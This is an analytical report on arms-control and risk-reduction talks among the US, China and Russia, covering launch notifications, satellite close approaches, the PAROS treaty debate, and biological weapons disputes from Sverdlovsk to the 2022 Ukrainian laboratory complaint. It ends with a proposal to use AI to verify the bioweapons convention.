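China and Russia have one clear risk-reduction measure, which predates all of these talks. In October 2009 they agreed to notify each other of ballistic missile and space rocket launches. In December 2020 their defence ministers extended the agreement for another ten years.

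Launch notices are useful largely because Russia's test missiles cross most of the continent, flying from the country's north-west to the Kamchatka peninsula on the Pacific. A warning officer who has a notice can compare the launch site, time and direction it lists with what the sensors show. A launch that matches is probably a test, so the officer can concentrate on any that do not.

The agreement is a standing procedure, the fourth kind of result, with some features of the fifth. Each side can use its own radars and satellites to look for launches the other failed to announce. The two governments do not publish their notices, so outsiders cannot count them. The best public evidence that the system works is that both governments chose to renew it after a decade.

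The agreement covers satellite launches but not what satellites do in orbit, so it would not help if a Russian craft approached a Chinese one unannounced. The biosecurity and AI talks have produced nothing comparable.

China has been slower to make such arrangements with the United States than with Russia. *China Silent on U.S. Risk Reduction Proposals* (Liang and Kuramitsu, 2024) reports that American officials complained China had given no "substantive response" to three proposals on strategic risks. China evidently does not object to launch notices in principle. Trust seems to make these measures easier to agree on, although rivals need them more.

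### Partners against Washington, or wary neighbours

The talks seem mainly intended to align the two countries against the United States. The Russian summaries list American biological activities as a shared concern. In May 2026 the presidents condemned Golden Dome as a threat to global strategic stability, according to Dawn's *Xi and Putin unite in criticism of US on nuclear, security issues* (2026). Yet their joint statement of the same day, translated in Sinocism's *Joint Statement of the People's Republic of China and the Russian Federation* (2026), describes the relationship as "not being directed against any third country". The Polish research institute PISM studied a series of the two countries' joint statements and found a shared view of the West as the main threat.

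The consultations arguably have a second purpose, which is to manage distrust between neighbours. The two countries share a border of more than 4,000 kilometres and fought over part of it in 1969. Their 2001 friendship treaty, which the presidents extended for five years in May 2026, contains promises that would be odd between states with nothing to fear from each other. In Article 2 they promise not to use nuclear weapons first against each other or aim strategic nuclear missiles at each other. The promise about aiming is nearly impossible to verify, since crews can retarget a missile quickly and without outward sign. Article 9 imposes a rare legal duty to consult, requiring them to do so at once if either believes that its security is under threat.

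The balance between the two has also shifted towards China. PISM finds that Chinese ideas and phrases dominate the joint statements. After the May 2026 summit, Moscow said it hoped to run its leading AI model on Chinese chips, according to the Asia Society. Depending on China for such equipment would give Russia a reason to want to know China's plans. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *China and Russia Hold Strategic Security Consultation* (2025) claims that a round chaired by Wang Yi and Sergei Shoigu "enhanced strategic mutual trust", which implies that trust between the two governments had been incomplete.

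This is thin evidence about the talks on space, biology and AI, because the treaty and the launch agreement show only that the two governments have managed distrust elsewhere. But partners who worried about each other would be unlikely to say so publicly, so their silence is weaker evidence against distrust than it would be between rivals. For now, alignment explains the public record better, but the record does not rule out that the two governments use the talks to manage distrust.

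Delegation lists would help to show whether the consultations are meant to align the two countries' positions or to manage distrust between them. Alignment requires diplomats who know the UN committees. To manage distrust, the two sides would need officers from the missile-warning and satellite forces, and health officials from the border regions. The new consultation between the defence ministries is therefore worth watching, especially if later rounds move from the international situation to specific equipment.

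Meetings that cluster before UN sessions suggest that China and Russia are preparing positions, and the AI talks of February 2024 fit that pattern. A meeting called at short notice after a laboratory accident or a close pass between a Russian and a Chinese satellite would suggest distrust.

Votes and speeches are relatively easy to obtain. If the AI talks are meant to align positions, the gap between Russia and China over autonomous weapons should narrow. Researchers could check this by comparing Chinese and Russian speeches before and after each bilateral round. In June 2026, for example, Shen Jian, China's disarmament ambassador, told a UN meeting that China gives priority to preventing risks from military AI, according to Fudan University (2026).

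A serious quarrel between Beijing and Moscow would best show whether their talks reduce the risk between them or serve only to coordinate against Washington. Talks that served only to coordinate would lose much of their purpose and probably lapse. If the two governments kept exchanging launch notices during the quarrel, and added notices about satellites or outbreaks, they would be using the channel to protect themselves from each other.

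## What talks on space security have produced

Rival governments have discussed space security since the Cold War. Their firmest result is a 1988 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union to notify each other of missile launches. No similar agreement requires the United States and China, or the United States and Russia, to tell each other what their satellites will do in orbit. Officials still largely improvise when two spacecraft come close to each other.

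### When one satellite approaches another

In February 2020 General John Raymond, then head of the US Space Force, disclosed that two Russian satellites had followed an American spy satellite and come within about 100 miles of it. Russia had described the mission as a test of equipment for inspecting its own satellites.

Tracking data show when one satellite approaches another, but not why. The approaching satellite may be taking photographs, listening to radio signals, practising navigation or moving into position for an attack.

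When a foreign satellite approaches one of their own, officers can move theirs, but that uses up fuel, interrupts the satellite's work and shows the other side which satellites matter most. They can protest, if they know whom to call and don't mind revealing how well they track objects. They can also jam or disable the foreign satellite, which would start a needless conflict if it was harmless. In peacetime they will probably wait and watch, but during a crisis over Taiwan or Ukraine they might take the same manoeuvre for the start of a war.

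Raju (2026) points out in *Space security governance* that the law gives states little guidance on close approaches, with no explicit duty to announce them or to keep a distance from each other's spacecraft. In March 2025 some US officials accused China of practising "dogfighting" in space. The manoeuvres involved only five Chinese craft, and Raju finds no evidence that they were preparation for combat, though a military that wanted to rehearse an attack would also use its own satellites. In January 2025 China launched a craft to test refuelling in orbit but released little information about it, so American experts could only speculate about its manoeuvres in June and November.

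### Talks between Washington and Moscow

The US and Soviet foreign ministers signed the launch notification agreement in Moscow on 31 May 1988. At least 24 hours before launching a long-range ballistic missile from land or from a submarine, each side must tell the other the planned date, launch area and impact area. Russia took over the Soviet Union's obligations, and when it suspended its participation in New START in February 2023, it promised to keep sending these notices.

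The agreement has probably lasted because a notice reveals only what the other side's sensors would detect a day later. Notice of a satellite's manoeuvres could do more harm, because it might give away an intelligence operation. Even launches of space rockets, which the China-Russia agreement of 2009 covers, proved difficult to add. The United States and Russia agreed in 2000 to announce those too, but they linked the plan to a joint warning centre in Moscow that never opened.

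On 27 July 2020, American and Russian officials met in Vienna for their first space security exchange since 2013. Christopher Ford, an assistant secretary of state, led the American delegation. Four days earlier, US Space Command had accused Russia of testing an anti-satellite weapon after one of two Russian craft that had followed an American spy satellite released an object into orbit. Porras, a space security researcher, wrote that the 13 hours of talks had reportedly accomplished little, with the Russians still asking for a binding treaty and the Americans for voluntary measures. The two sides announced no procedure for handling close approaches between satellites.

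### Talks between Washington and Beijing

Since April 2011, American law has barred NASA from spending money on bilateral cooperation or coordination with China unless Congress authorises it. The restriction, known as the Wolf Amendment after Representative Frank Wolf, began as a clause in a spending act, and Congress has renewed it since. Later versions also let NASA proceed if it certifies, after consulting the FBI, that the contact carries no risk of giving China sensitive technology. Supporters see the clause as protection against espionage, but it slows down the agency whose engineers best understand collision risks. It does not bind the State Department or the armed forces, so it cannot explain every failure of communication.

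In June 2015 the United States and China agreed to hold regular consultations on civil space and separate exchanges on space security. The State Department, which led the American side, and the China National Space Administration held the first civil round in Beijing on 28 September, covering debris, collision avoidance and Earth observation. They held further civil rounds in Washington in October 2016 and in Beijing in November 2017. Diplomats held the first space security exchange in Washington in May 2016. The officials learned who their counterparts were and exchanged some information, but published no agreed procedure for an emergency in orbit.

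Saalman (2022) reports in *Navigating Chinese–Russian Nuclear and Space Convergence and Divergence* that off-the-record Track 1.5 meetings revealed that China might consider attacking American space assets during a conflict. Diplomats would probably not have included this in an official summary of the talks.

The two governments discussed space again on 6 November 2023, at their first arms control meeting in nearly five years. Sun Xiaobo, the Chinese arms control director, met Mallory Stewart, a US assistant secretary of state, in Washington. Kuramitsu (2023), comparing the two governments' statements in *China, U.S. Hold Rare Arms Control Talks*, reports that both called the discussion candid, in-depth and constructive and listed outer space among the subjects. The Americans emphasised Chinese nuclear transparency and practical steps to reduce risk, and the Chinese "mutual respect". A senior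 US official told Reuters the next day, "I wouldn't say we learned anything new from them".

Neither statement mentioned the most concrete part of the meeting, the American delegation's proposals for notices of missile launches, a crisis hotline and "space deconfliction", which means arranging in advance how two countries' spacecraft will stay out of each other's way. President Biden and President Xi met nine days later and agreed that their officials would continue consultations on arms control. According to Liang and Kuramitsu, Bonnie Jenkins, the under secretary of state for arms control, told a Senate committee on 15 May 2024 that China had declined a second meeting and had given no substantive answer to any of the proposals. China suspended arms control talks altogether that July.

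China has long argued that openness favours the stronger nuclear power, which may be why it did not answer. Yet it exchanges launch notices with Russia, and in September 2024, two months after suspending the talks, it gave Washington some advance notice before firing a long-range missile into the Pacific. China apparently preferred to decide case by case rather than commit to giving notice every time. Occasional notice is better than none, but an American warning officer cannot infer anything from a missing notice unless China has promised to send one before every launch.

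### The space station and the Starlink satellites

On 6 December 2021 China complained to the UN secretary-general that Starlink internet satellites, operated by the American company SpaceX, had twice forced its space station to move. The Space Review's *The Starlink-China Space Station near-collision* (2022) reproduces the main parts of the Chinese complaint and the American reply, and includes an analysis by the astrophysicist Jonathan McDowell based on public orbital data.

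The first encounter was on 1 July 2021, when Starlink-1095 was descending from its working orbit for disposal. McDowell calculated that it would have passed within about a kilometre of the station at roughly 13:15 UTC, and China moved the station at 09:50. The satellite seems to have made a small avoidance manoeuvre at about the same time. If so, both craft moved without either operator telling the other, and two craft that move the same way can end up as close as before.

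The second, on 21 October, involved Starlink-2305, which was still climbing to its working orbit. McDowell again predicted a pass within a kilometre, at about 22:00 UTC, and the station moved almost 19 hours before it. China complained that the satellite was manoeuvring continuously and that its plan was unknown. Even very small manoeuvres matter over that length of time. If a satellite changes its speed along its orbit by a small amount Δv, after a time t it will be about 3 × Δv × t from where it would otherwise have been. A change of one centimetre per second would shift it by about two kilometres in 19 hours, twice the predicted distance, so the Chinese controllers could not rely on their forecast without the manoeuvre plan.

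The United States replied on 28 January 2022 that its Space Command had not estimated a significant probability of collision in either case, so it had no reason to send an emergency warning. It also said it knew of no Chinese attempt to contact it before the complaint. A Chinese spokesman said that China had emailed the United States several times after the incidents and received no answer. A SpaceX vice president had said that the company checked for close approaches to the Chinese station and gave the information to the State Department, adding, "I don't know what happens after".

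The two governments' accounts of the danger are easier to reconcile than their accounts of the emails, because a pass predicted at one kilometre may still carry a low probability of collision if both orbits are well known. China, however, did not know what manoeuvres were planned for the satellite, and it had astronauts aboard its station. NASA looks more closely at any object due to enter a box 4 kilometres deep and 50 kilometres on each side around the International Space Station, and McDowell's predicted passes would have fallen well inside a box of that size. China's caution was therefore reasonable by American standards, even if the Americans were right about the probability of a collision.

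### What a useful warning contains

The 2021 case suggests a short list of what one operator needs to tell another.

| Item | What the recipient can do with it | What happened in 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| The identity of both craft | Find them in its own tracking data | China named the satellites, but only in a complaint sent weeks or months later |
| The time of closest approach | Work out how long it has to decide | The complaint gave only the dates |
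| The predicted distance and its margin of error | Estimate the chance of a collision | Neither government published them |
| Each side's planned manoeuvres | Correct its forecast | China said Starlink-2305's plan was unknown |
| Who will move and who will hold still | Avoid a double dodge | No agreement; both craft probably moved in July |
| A named contact and a time to reply by | Confirm or object | The two sides disagreed about whether China had written at all |

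The fifth item turns information into coordination. The Space Review's *Opening lines of communications for space safety* reports remarks by Alvin Drew, NASA's director of space sustainability, at a congress in Sydney. Drew said that for years NASA had sent China notes asking it to hold its craft still while the American craft moved. NASA often got no reply, and once the Chinese craft moved anyway, luckily without harm. Drew said contact had been limited to emails and electronic dropboxes for "political and legal reasons."

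On 1 October 2025, the day before Drew spoke, the Chinese space agency initiated contact with NASA to warn of a possible satellite collision. *China reached out to NASA to avoid a potential satellite collision* also reports that the agency recommended that NASA not maneuver its satellite and offered to move the Chinese one. Drew said this had never happened before. The message settled who would move, which was the main thing missing in 2021. However, this is a single case, known from the American side's account, and neither government has announced a procedure requiring such messages in future.

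Some people at the congress wondered whether China had become more committed to safety or simply had more to lose now that it was launching its own large satellite networks. The second motive is probably more dependable, because China will have more to lose with every launch.

Companies have the more basic problem of finding the right person to call. An Amazon manager estimated that about 1,500 working satellites pass through the orbits of the company's network and that Amazon had contact details for the operators of only half. Peng Zhang of GalaxySpace, a Chinese satellite company, made the same complaint. The International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency that coordinates radio frequencies, planned to help the main operators exchange contact details. A shared directory would not need a treaty and would reveal almost nothing secret.

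An agreed procedure can also fail in practice. China and the Philippines announced in January 2023 that they would set up a system for giving notice of rocket launches, after Chinese debris fell in Philippine waters. Raju reports that more debris fell in August 2025 and that the Philippine government was still asking China for more active warnings of where it would land.

### A ban on weapons or rules of behaviour

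Russia and China want a treaty that bans weapons in space, while the United States and its allies want to begin with voluntary rules about how states behave there. The treaty idea is older; the Soviet Union submitted a draft in 1981, according to *The History of PAROS* (2025), published by VCDNP, a disarmament centre in Vienna. PAROS is the UN's abbreviation for the prevention of an arms race in outer space. Russia and China introduced their own draft in February 2008 and revised it in 2014. States that joined the treaty would promise not to place any weapon in orbit and not to use or threaten force against one another's space objects.

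Weeden (2023), in *Takeaways from the UN Open-Ended Working Group on Reducing Space Threats*, traces decades of deadlock to a disagreement about what the main threat is. Russia and China see it as weapons in orbit, while the United States focuses on dangerous acts, whatever equipment a state uses. In April 2022, for instance, the United States pledged not to conduct destructive tests of ground-launched anti-satellite missiles, and that December the UN General Assembly called on other states to do the same. Debris from such tests can endanger spacecraft for years. According to NASA, the International Space Station had to dodge a fragment in November 2024 from a satellite that China had destroyed in 2007.

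Each proposal would restrict the other side more than the side that proposed it. The draft treaty would not stop China or Russia from building and testing anti-satellite missiles on the ground, but it would ban the interceptors that the United States plans to put in orbit for Golden Dome. Raju writes that these would be the first weapons any state had openly deployed in orbit. The United States gave up little with its own promise, since it had already shot down satellites in 1985 and 2008 and the promise did not restrict Golden Dome.

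The main American objection to the treaty is that compliance would be hard to verify. Whether a satellite violates a ban on weapons depends on its purpose, which tracking cannot show. Inspectors could examine satellites before launch, but governments would have to show them their most secret payloads, and inspectors still could not be sure of the purpose of dual-use equipment such as a robotic arm. The United States also argues that the draft defines a weapon in space poorly and fails to cover the full range of threats.

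Russia and China replied in papers to the Conference on Disarmament, the negotiating forum in Geneva, that reliable verification was not yet practical and would be very expensive. They proposed agreeing on the ban first and adding verification later in a protocol. On this view, waiting for perfect inspection only gives states time to deploy weapons that will be harder to remove afterwards. They can also point out that the Outer Space Treaty bans nuclear weapons in orbit without any inspection system.

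That precedent supports their case less than it seems to. States had little military reason to keep nuclear weapons in orbit in 1967, whereas a conventional weapon disguised as a repair craft could be very useful. A government that obeyed an unverified ban might not discover a rival's violation until its own satellites stopped working.

Rules of behaviour are easier to check, because radars can measure a distance and everyone can see a cloud of debris. But a state could follow every rule until the day it attacked. A spacecraft waiting legally outside an agreed distance might still be close enough to strike within hours. These rules mainly protect against accidents and misreadings, and they give some warning when a state breaks them.

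Western governments have generally presented voluntary measures as a quicker first stage that could lead to a legal instrument, according to the Canadian Pugwash Group's *Remarks for WG on “Disruptive Technologies and their Implications for Conflict”* (2025). Most states seem willing to support both voluntary measures and a treaty. Porras cites a UN vote as evidence that the great majority favour a treaty, yet 163 governments also backed a British-drafted resolution for a working group on responsible behaviour. China and Russia were among the eight that voted against it, as Payload's *UN Committee Votes “Yes” on Space Norms Resolution* reports. An expert group that met in 2023 and 2024 agreed by consensus on a report that included language on how the two approaches complement each other, according to Wilton Park's *Past and future discussions on PAROS*.

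The great powers have not built on that report. In 2024 the Security Council rejected a Russian draft resolution on all types of weapons in space, a month after a US-Japanese draft on weapons of mass destruction failed, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *UN Security Council Rejects Russia-backed Resolution on Banning Weapons in Space*. In the General Assembly's disarmament committee in 2025, only the United States and Israel voted against the annual resolution on preventing an arms race in space. Washington objected to the resolution's mention of the Russian-Chinese draft, calling the draft "a failure".

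### The UN working group in late 2026

A UN working group open to all member states now handles the dispute. The General Assembly created the group by merging two planned ones, one for rules of behaviour and one for a binding agreement. UNODA's *Open-ended working group on the prevention of an arms race* (2025) lists two five-day sessions a year from 2025 to 2028, after which the group is supposed to make recommendations.

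Delegations spent much of the talks' first year on procedure. In April 2025 they could not agree on an agenda or on whether outside organisations could attend, and Russia reportedly kept raising procedural objections. They agreed on an agenda in July. West, a researcher at the Canadian institute Project Ploughshares, and a co-author saw only cautious progress in the July session and noted that delegations had stayed silent on key threats.

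The third session, in July 2026, was more substantive. Secure World Foundation's *Statement to the Open-ended Working Group* (2026) suggested advance notice of launches, manoeuvres and close approaches where possible, and a promise not to approach another state's satellite without consent. The foundation, a non-profit that works on space sustainability, also pointed to Article XI of the Outer Space Treaty, under which members already agree to inform the UN about their space activities as far as feasible. States could use that article to announce a repair mission without negotiating a new agreement.

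The fourth session apparently took place in Geneva from 23 to 27 November 2026, the dates listed in the United Nations' *Session Program* (2026). The second year of talks had arguably produced very little by the time delegations left, according to Newsroom America's *UN Space Arms Talks Stall as Military Space Race Accelerates* (2026), which summarises reporting by Breaking Defense. West told Breaking Defense that the opposing powers were so deeply divided that they seemed to be living in two different worlds.

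A comprehensive treaty looks out of reach in the four remaining sessions, but a narrower result may be possible. VCDNP's *Unlocking Progress on PAROS* (2025) describes a workshop where participants focused only on close approaches between satellites and combined national statements, domestic regulation and ways to calm a dispute. Notice of close approaches would suit both camps, since governments could adopt it voluntarily now and write it into a treaty later. They would still have to decide how to handle spy satellites, whose owners are least willing to disclose where the satellites are going.

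## What talks on biological weapons and biosecurity have produced

The United States and Russia still notify each other of launches, but no similar arrangement exists in biology. The closest was a 1992 agreement that let Britain, the United States and Russia visit one another's laboratories, and it lapsed within about four years. Otherwise, rival governments have mostly used talks on biological weapons and biosecurity to question each other's honesty, including at the UN Security Council in 2022.

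### Why reassurance is hard

The Biological Weapons Convention bans biological agents according to their purpose instead of listing them. Members may keep dangerous organisms for peaceful or protective work, in types and quantities that fit that work. CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), part of a series of daily reports on the convention's meetings, points out that the ban therefore also covers diseases nobody has discovered yet. The drawback is that an inspector who finds anthrax in a freezer cannot call it a violation until someone establishes what it is for.

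Observing disease research may not reveal whether its purpose is peaceful or military. The US Defense Intelligence Agency once called the two kinds of research "virtually indistinguishable". A defence laboratory testing whether a vaccine protects soldiers against airborne anthrax has to expose animals to airborne anthrax. It also has a legitimate reason for secrecy, because a list of the diseases it cannot yet protect against would help an attacker.

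The cause of an outbreak is also hard to determine, because the first patients can look the same whether they caught the disease from animals, from a laboratory leak or in an attack. The best evidence is autopsy samples and records of patients' movements and the wind. The government under suspicion usually holds all of this evidence, and some of it decays.

### Sverdlovsk, 1979

An anthrax outbreak that began in April 1979 killed at least 68 people in Sverdlovsk, a Soviet industrial city now called Yekaterinburg. *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001) traces how the news reached Washington. In October 1979 a Russian émigré newspaper in Frankfurt reported that a germ accident had killed thousands. American analysts went back to satellite images from the spring and found roadblocks and decontamination trucks around Compound 19, a military site in the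 city.

They did not fully agree on what this meant. In the Weapon and Space Systems Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Assessment* (1980), most of them thought the site very probably still had an active weapons programme. The State Department accepted that the accident had involved weapons stocks but thought the evidence too weak to show current production.

Washington raised the matter in Moscow on 17 March 1980, while the convention's first review conference was meeting in Geneva. The Soviet Foreign Ministry replied three days later that anthrax had broken out naturally among livestock and that people had fallen ill after eating meat sold in breach of veterinary rules. It added that the episode had nothing to do with the convention, so the Americans had no basis for asking. The U.S. State Department's *Telegram From the Embassy in the Soviet Union* (1980) gives the reply in full.

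Viktor Komplektov, the official who delivered the reply, also complained that the American ambassador's private remarks had appeared in the press within a day. His complaint had some merit. Time's *Infected meat or a weapon?* reported that a State Department spokesman had spoken publicly of "disturbing indications" of a violation and had cited an epidemic that apparently killed hundreds. A government has little reason to admit anything in a consultation that the other side is conducting partly through newspapers. But Moscow was hiding a very large illegal programme and would probably have lied even if the talks had stayed private.

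The exchange dragged on for years. In July 1988 an American embassy officer asked again for information through official channels, and a Soviet diplomat wondered whether the unsigned paper he had received counted as an official request, the U.S. State Department recorded. The Soviets replied in writing in August. They also requested information about American biological defence sites and complained that Washington was late with reports it had agreed to provide, according to a cable from the U.S. State Department (1988). The U.S. State Department's *Demarche to Soviets on the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC)* (1989) shows that the Americans took nine months to answer that request. By then both sides were asking and answering questions, as they should in a consultation, but Moscow still blamed contaminated meat for the Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak.

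Independent expertise did not help much either. The CIA showed its evidence to Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, who doubted it. Local vets had reported animal deaths before doctors reported human ones, and an American professor living in Sverdlovsk had noticed nothing unusual. After Soviet scientists presented autopsy data in the United States in 1988, Meselson called the meat explanation "completely plausible and consistent" with what was known about anthrax.

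The Soviet claim that tainted meat caused the 1979 anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk was false. Boris Yeltsin, who had been the region's Communist Party chief at the time, told President George Bush in February 1992 that the outbreak came from an accident at a weapons facility. Matthew Meselson's team visited the city that June and again in August 1993. Autopsy slides showed the damage that inhaled anthrax causes, and the researchers' map showed that nearly all the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of Compound 19, a military site. Deaths had continued for nearly two months, which had seemed too long for a single cloud of spores, but experiments from the 1950s showed that inhaled anthrax can take weeks to make someone ill.

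Meselson published the findings in November 1994, more than fifteen years after the outbreak. They showed where the spores came from but not why they were there. Meselson estimated that less than a gram had escaped, an amount that might fit defensive research, which the convention allows. American weapons specialists thought that pounds must have escaped. Ken Alibek, a defected former deputy head of the Soviet programme, said that Compound 19 produced anthrax on an industrial scale. People from the programme later blamed the leak on maintenance staff who had failed to replace a filter. In 1998 a Russian general still denied the whole story.

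The delay mattered because the programme continued. Wampler and Blanton report that after the accident Moscow opened a new site at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, with an estimated capacity to produce 300 tons of anthrax spores in 220 days. American officials did not learn the programme's full extent until the 1990s. For a decade Moscow had given false answers to questions raised through diplomatic channels, and the truth came from defectors, a new government and access to the site.

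### The Trilateral Statement, 1992

One of those defections led to the three-way visits. Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Leningrad institute, reached Britain in 1989 and described Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian network that was developing weapons. Britain and the United States confronted Moscow privately in 1990. Their experts visited four Soviet sites in January 1991, and a Soviet team toured American sites that December.

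Yeltsin banned Russia's biological weapons programme in April 1992, but he suspected his military was deceiving him. That September, British, American and Russian officials met in Moscow and issued the Trilateral Statement. Russia said it had ended offensive research, closed a test site, cut the staff of its military biological programme by half and cut funding by 30 per cent. The three governments then set out how they would build confidence in these claims.

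| What the statement provided for | What followed |
|---|---|
| Visits to any non-military biological site at any time, with unrestricted access, sampling, interviews and recording | British and American teams visited Russian sites in October 1993 and January 1994 |
| Comparable visits to American and British sites afterwards | Russian teams made them in early 1994 |
| A working group to arrange visits to military biological sites | The three sides never agreed on the rules, and no visit took place |
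| Consideration of a confidential exchange about past weapons programmes | Russia never gave an account that satisfied London and Washington |

The first visits were useful. At Pokrov, east of Moscow, the visitors saw hardened bunkers and incubators for growing viruses in eggs, on a scale that was hard to explain by vaccine production alone. But the Russian side did not concede that the plant had been built for weapons, and the statement did not name anyone to rule on the matter.

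The Russians then made return visits to sites they chose, including two that belonged to the drug company Pfizer. One, in Indiana, was a plant that the US Army had built during the Second World War to produce anthrax and that Pfizer later used to make antibiotics. Russian visitors reportedly treated its wartime features as grounds for suspicion, much as the Americans had treated the bunkers at Pokrov. Pfizer was not a party to any treaty and had trade secrets to protect, and the experience helped turn the American drug industry against inspections.

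A more basic problem with reciprocity was that the two sides disagreed about the purpose of the visits. The United States had renounced biological weapons in 1969 and saw the visits as a way to confirm that Russia had now done the same. The Russian military took equal visits to mean that both countries were equally under suspicion, and its officers would not accept a process that treated Russia as the only suspect. Both positions were reasonable, which is partly why the negotiators could not agree on the rules for military sites.

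Britain and the United States most wanted to see three institutes run by the Russian defence ministry, including the one at Compound 19. Talks about access continued until about 1996 and then stopped, though no government formally ended them. Western leaders had other priorities in Russia, above all its nuclear weapons and Yeltsin's political survival, and did not press for access as hard as they might have. Still, the best explanation for the collapse is that the Russian military did not want anyone to see the institutes. A lack of reciprocity cannot explain why they stayed closed, since Russia could have asked to see American military laboratories in return. Since 2021 the US State Department has stated outright that Russia has an offensive biological weapons programme, which Russia denies.

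The order of the steps matters for rivals considering a similar arrangement today. The three governments began with civilian sites, where access was easier, and left military sites to later negotiations. By the time they were negotiating access to the military sites, Russia had already made its return visits, so it had less to lose by refusing.

Negotiations among the wider membership of the Biological Weapons Convention also failed. Members spent much of the 1990s working on a protocol that included declarations and visits, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001. American officials argued that it would fail to catch violators and would expose the secrets of laboratories that complied. Both objections stem from dual use, since inspectors could be deceived during a visit short enough to protect secrets. Fluegel (2025), in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump’s UN Speech Presents a Window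 of Opportunity*, writes that discussion of verification has largely stagnated since then.

### The complaint over Ukrainian laboratories, 2022

The convention's members have held only two formal meetings under its consultation clause. Cuba requested the first in 1997, alleging that an American aircraft had dropped a crop pest, and the meeting ended inconclusively. Russia requested the second in June 2022, four months after invading Ukraine, to discuss Ukrainian laboratories that the US Defense Department had supported. Members met in Geneva that August and September.

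Russia based its case on documents that it said its forces had obtained in Ukraine, which concerned work on dangerous pathogens and on diseases carried by bats and migratory birds. It asked why a defence ministry was paying for public health, and why the cooperation did not appear in the annual reports that members make to reassure one another. It also cited a Ukrainian company's enquiry about whether a Turkish drone could carry spraying equipment, and an American patent for a drone that could release infected insects. Ukraine had ordered laboratories to destroy samples when the invasion began, which Russia presented as a cover-up.

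The United States and Ukraine replied that the programme was public and had begun as a way to secure germs and expertise left over from the Soviet weapons programme. According to the Pentagon, it had supported 46 Ukrainian laboratories, clinics and diagnostic sites over two decades. Health services study local animals to learn which diseases may spread to people. The World Health Organization (WHO) had advised Ukraine to destroy dangerous samples so that shelling could not release them.

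The American and Ukrainian account is much stronger than Russia's. Russia produced evidence of disease research and defence funding, neither of which the convention forbids, but nothing that showed a weapon or a plan to make one. A patent for a device does not prove that anyone built it. Russia did raise a fair question about gaps in the annual reports, and in a less hostile setting the two sides might have resolved it by correcting the reports.

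The Geneva meeting ended without an agreed conclusion. Russia then became the first country to use the convention's clause allowing complaints to the Security Council, and proposed that a commission of all fifteen council members investigate. On 2 November 2022 Russia and China voted for the proposal, the United States, Britain and France voted against, and the other ten members abstained. A UN disarmament official had told the council that the UN knew of no biological weapons programme in Ukraine but had neither the mandate nor the capacity to investigate.

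It was easy to use the procedure to accuse another member. Any member can demand a meeting, and the accuser chooses which documents to submit. The accused has to show that something does not exist. No inspectors can check, and because members decide by consensus, either side can block a finding. Russia had announced its conclusions to the Security Council in March, so its diplomats could not accept an answer in Geneva. When the meeting failed, Moscow could cite the failure as grounds for the next step.

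The accused governments denied both the 1980 accusation, which was accurate, and the 2022 accusation, which was almost certainly false. An outsider who had only the diplomatic statements from each dispute would have had trouble telling which denial was true.

### Laboratory cooperation between the United States and China

American and Chinese health officials once had a better source of reassurance because they worked in the same buildings. After the SARS epidemic of 2002-2003, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) enlarged its Beijing office, and in 2005 the two governments began a joint programme on emerging infections. When a new bird flu, H7N9, infected people in 2013, Chinese scientists quickly published its genetic sequence and sent virus samples to the CDC. Although none of this was arms control, people who share samples and train together know whom to call and can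 tell a colleague's ordinary difficulties from a cover-up.

Cooperation was already shrinking before Covid-19. The CDC's staff in Beijing fell from about 47 in January 2017 to about 14 in early 2020, and an American who trained Chinese field epidemiologists left in July 2019. American officials complained in 2018 that China had withheld newer H7N9 samples for more than a year. In January 2018, US diplomats who had visited the Wuhan Institute of Virology reported in a cable that its new high-security laboratory was short of trained staff and that its scientists were interested in more American help. The cable later became famous as a warning. The diplomats apparently learned of the shortage from the institute's own people, so the cable also shows what ordinary contact can reveal.

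When the pandemic began, China did not accept an American offer to send a CDC team, although two Americans joined a WHO mission in February 2020. President Trump soon blamed the Wuhan Institute of Virology, and a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman suggested that the US Army had brought the virus to China. The virus's origin is still disputed, which makes laboratory safety hard to discuss calmly. In 2023 the United States barred the institute from federal funding for ten years. China presents the institute as a provider of international training. It ran eight workshops for developing countries between 2017 and 2025, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2026).

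One surviving product of the better years is the Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines, ten principles for scientists' codes of conduct that cover matters such as research oversight, training and care in publishing risky findings. They grew out of a Chinese proposal and a 2018 seminar in Tianjin. Tianjin University, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security in Baltimore and the InterAcademy Partnership, a network of science academies, led the drafting, and scientists from about twenty countries agreed on the text in July 2021. Chinese and American experts thus wrote common rules at one of the worst moments in their governments' relations, although the rules are voluntary and include no means of checking compliance. The WHO later drew on the guidelines for its own guidance.

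The governments have since disagreed even about these guidelines. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) records that the United States proposed deleting a sentence that mentioned them at the August 2026 session of the convention's working group. China answered that an earlier draft had said "endorse" and that it would accept nothing weaker than "acknowledge". Iran suggested "take note". No one seems to have objected to the principles themselves. China has promoted them heavily as a Chinese contribution to global rules, which may be why the United States wanted the sentence deleted.

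### The AI proposal and the working group

Trump's call in September 2025 for an AI system to verify the Biological Weapons Convention surprised diplomats, because the United States had resisted verification since 2001. Less than two minutes of his 58-minute speech dealt with biological weapons, according to The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026), and neither the White House nor the State Department published a plan.

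In TASS's *US President Trump’s initiative to halt bioweapons development 'is brilliant'*, the Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov praised the idea but added that governments should put it in writing at the international level. China largely ignored the proposal. A month later, Shen (2025), in *Statement by H.E. Ambassador SHEN Jian At the Thematic Debate*, called for a verification mechanism and a return to multilateral negotiations without mentioning it. Trump had introduced the proposal by blaming "reckless experiments overseas" for the pandemic, which probably made Beijing less receptive.

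DiNanno, the US under secretary for arms control, explained the idea at a lunchtime event in Geneva on 15 December 2025. He said AI might help governments fill in their annual reports, flag worrying research, watch supply chains and screen orders for DNA. He added that it could "possibly support eventual verification measures", but his closing remarks on verification did not connect it with AI. The Trench reports that the American speakers sidestepped questions about how to establish that such a system worked.

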